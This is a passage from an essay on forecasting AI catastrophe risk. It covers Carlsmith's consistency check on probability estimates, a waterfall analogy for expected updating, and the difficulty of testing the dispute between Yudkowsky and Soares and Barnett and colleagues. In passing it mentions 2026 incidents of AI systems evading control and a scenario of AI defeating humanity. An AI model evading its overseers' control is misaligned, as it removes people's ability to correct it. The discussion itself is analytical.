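0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But GPT-6 is far away and feels abstract, so when someone asks, she says 10%. If she breaks the question into parts, she may still guess that a scary smart GPT-6 would raise her estimate only to 20%, which gives 18% overall. She would then agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, with the sale to go through only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. When it does, she finds that she values the ticket at $50. (The example ignores the difficulty of collecting.)

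Carlsmith had made this mistake himself in an earlier report, where he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these estimates imply that if he saw such AI, he would be about 92% confident that things would go well. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realized he would be much more frightened than his estimates implied, and decided that 5% had been too low.

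The same check works on the LEAP panel's forecasts. Its median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures and thinks the two scenarios are equally likely should say 6% today. If she says 2%, she is forecasting as if she knew progress would be slow.

People can sometimes expect to become more worried without making a mistake. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after a mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your estimate will rise to 10%. You can't raise it to 10% now, because there is also a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate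 will fall to zero.

A skeptic who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe is in a similar boat, and should expect to worry more as it gets closer. The increase has a limit, though:

highest estimate on arrival = estimate now / P(arrival)

If the skeptic puts the risk at 1% and gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving in the period, its arrival alone can justify raising his estimate to at most 2%. If he expects to say 20% once it arrives, he should already be at 10% or more. The limits are stricter for very low estimates. Carlsmith mentions that the philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should see at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever finding evidence that raises it to 0.2%. The same rule applies to a proponent who is 99.99% sure of doom, who should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

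People who become more afraid as a risk gets closer aren't always judging it more accurately. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now because of that. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, because that self will have seen more evidence, but he calls this a judgment call. People can also be less alarmed up close than they expected, because they soon get used to machines that do astonishing things.

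He also criticizes some proponents. In 2018 he overheard one say, offhand, that evidence could make them more worried but only theoretical arguments could reassure them. In a low-bar test, good news can count for much less than bad news, but it must still count for something.

### Three different obstacles

People who say that near-term results can't test the claim may be describing any of three problems, which need different remedies.

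Sometimes the two sides don't make competing predictions. The 2026 break-ins fit Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that training won't reliably produce the behavior developers want. They also fit the middle stage that Barnett and colleagues describe, in which AI systems can evade control in some circumstances and people respond by fixing the problem. If such incidents were equally likely under both views, the likelihood ratio between the views would be 1, and a hundred more incidents wouldn't change it.

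A better question for this pair might be whether corrections to one model hold in its more capable successors. Barnett and colleagues should expect that they mostly will. Yudkowsky and Soares could predict that such corrections will keep failing, and then the next few years would test their view. They could instead say that corrections will hold until AI is strong enough to defeat humanity. That would be consistent with their theory, but it would confirm the charge that nothing before a catastrophe can count against the theory.

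In other cases the sides do make rival predictions, but the question is a weak proxy for catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration, proponents and skeptics disagreed sharply about whether the US government would require AI testing by 2030. The answer will show who understands American politics better, but the median forecaster on each side thought it had no bearing on catastrophe. A question about a step that the argument for catastrophe requires might help, as might a large number of independent questions that each provide a little evidence, but more precise wording won't.

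The remaining problem is that people can refuse to update their estimates after a good test produces a clear result. Barnett and colleagues say it makes no difference whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their past claims or whether those claims were always vague enough to fit anything. But the difference matters to a reader trying to learn from the dispute, because vagueness can be fixed by asking for a probability before the next result. Reinterpretation is a failure to accept a result that has already come in, and only a written record protects against it.

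Even with a record, an unchanged estimate doesn't prove that a proponent is stubborn. AI might improve faster than the proponent expected while governments respond better than expected in the same year, and the proponent could reasonably keep the same estimate. Readers can judge this only if the proponent said in advance how each development would change the estimate, as Christiano did for the mathematics olympiad.
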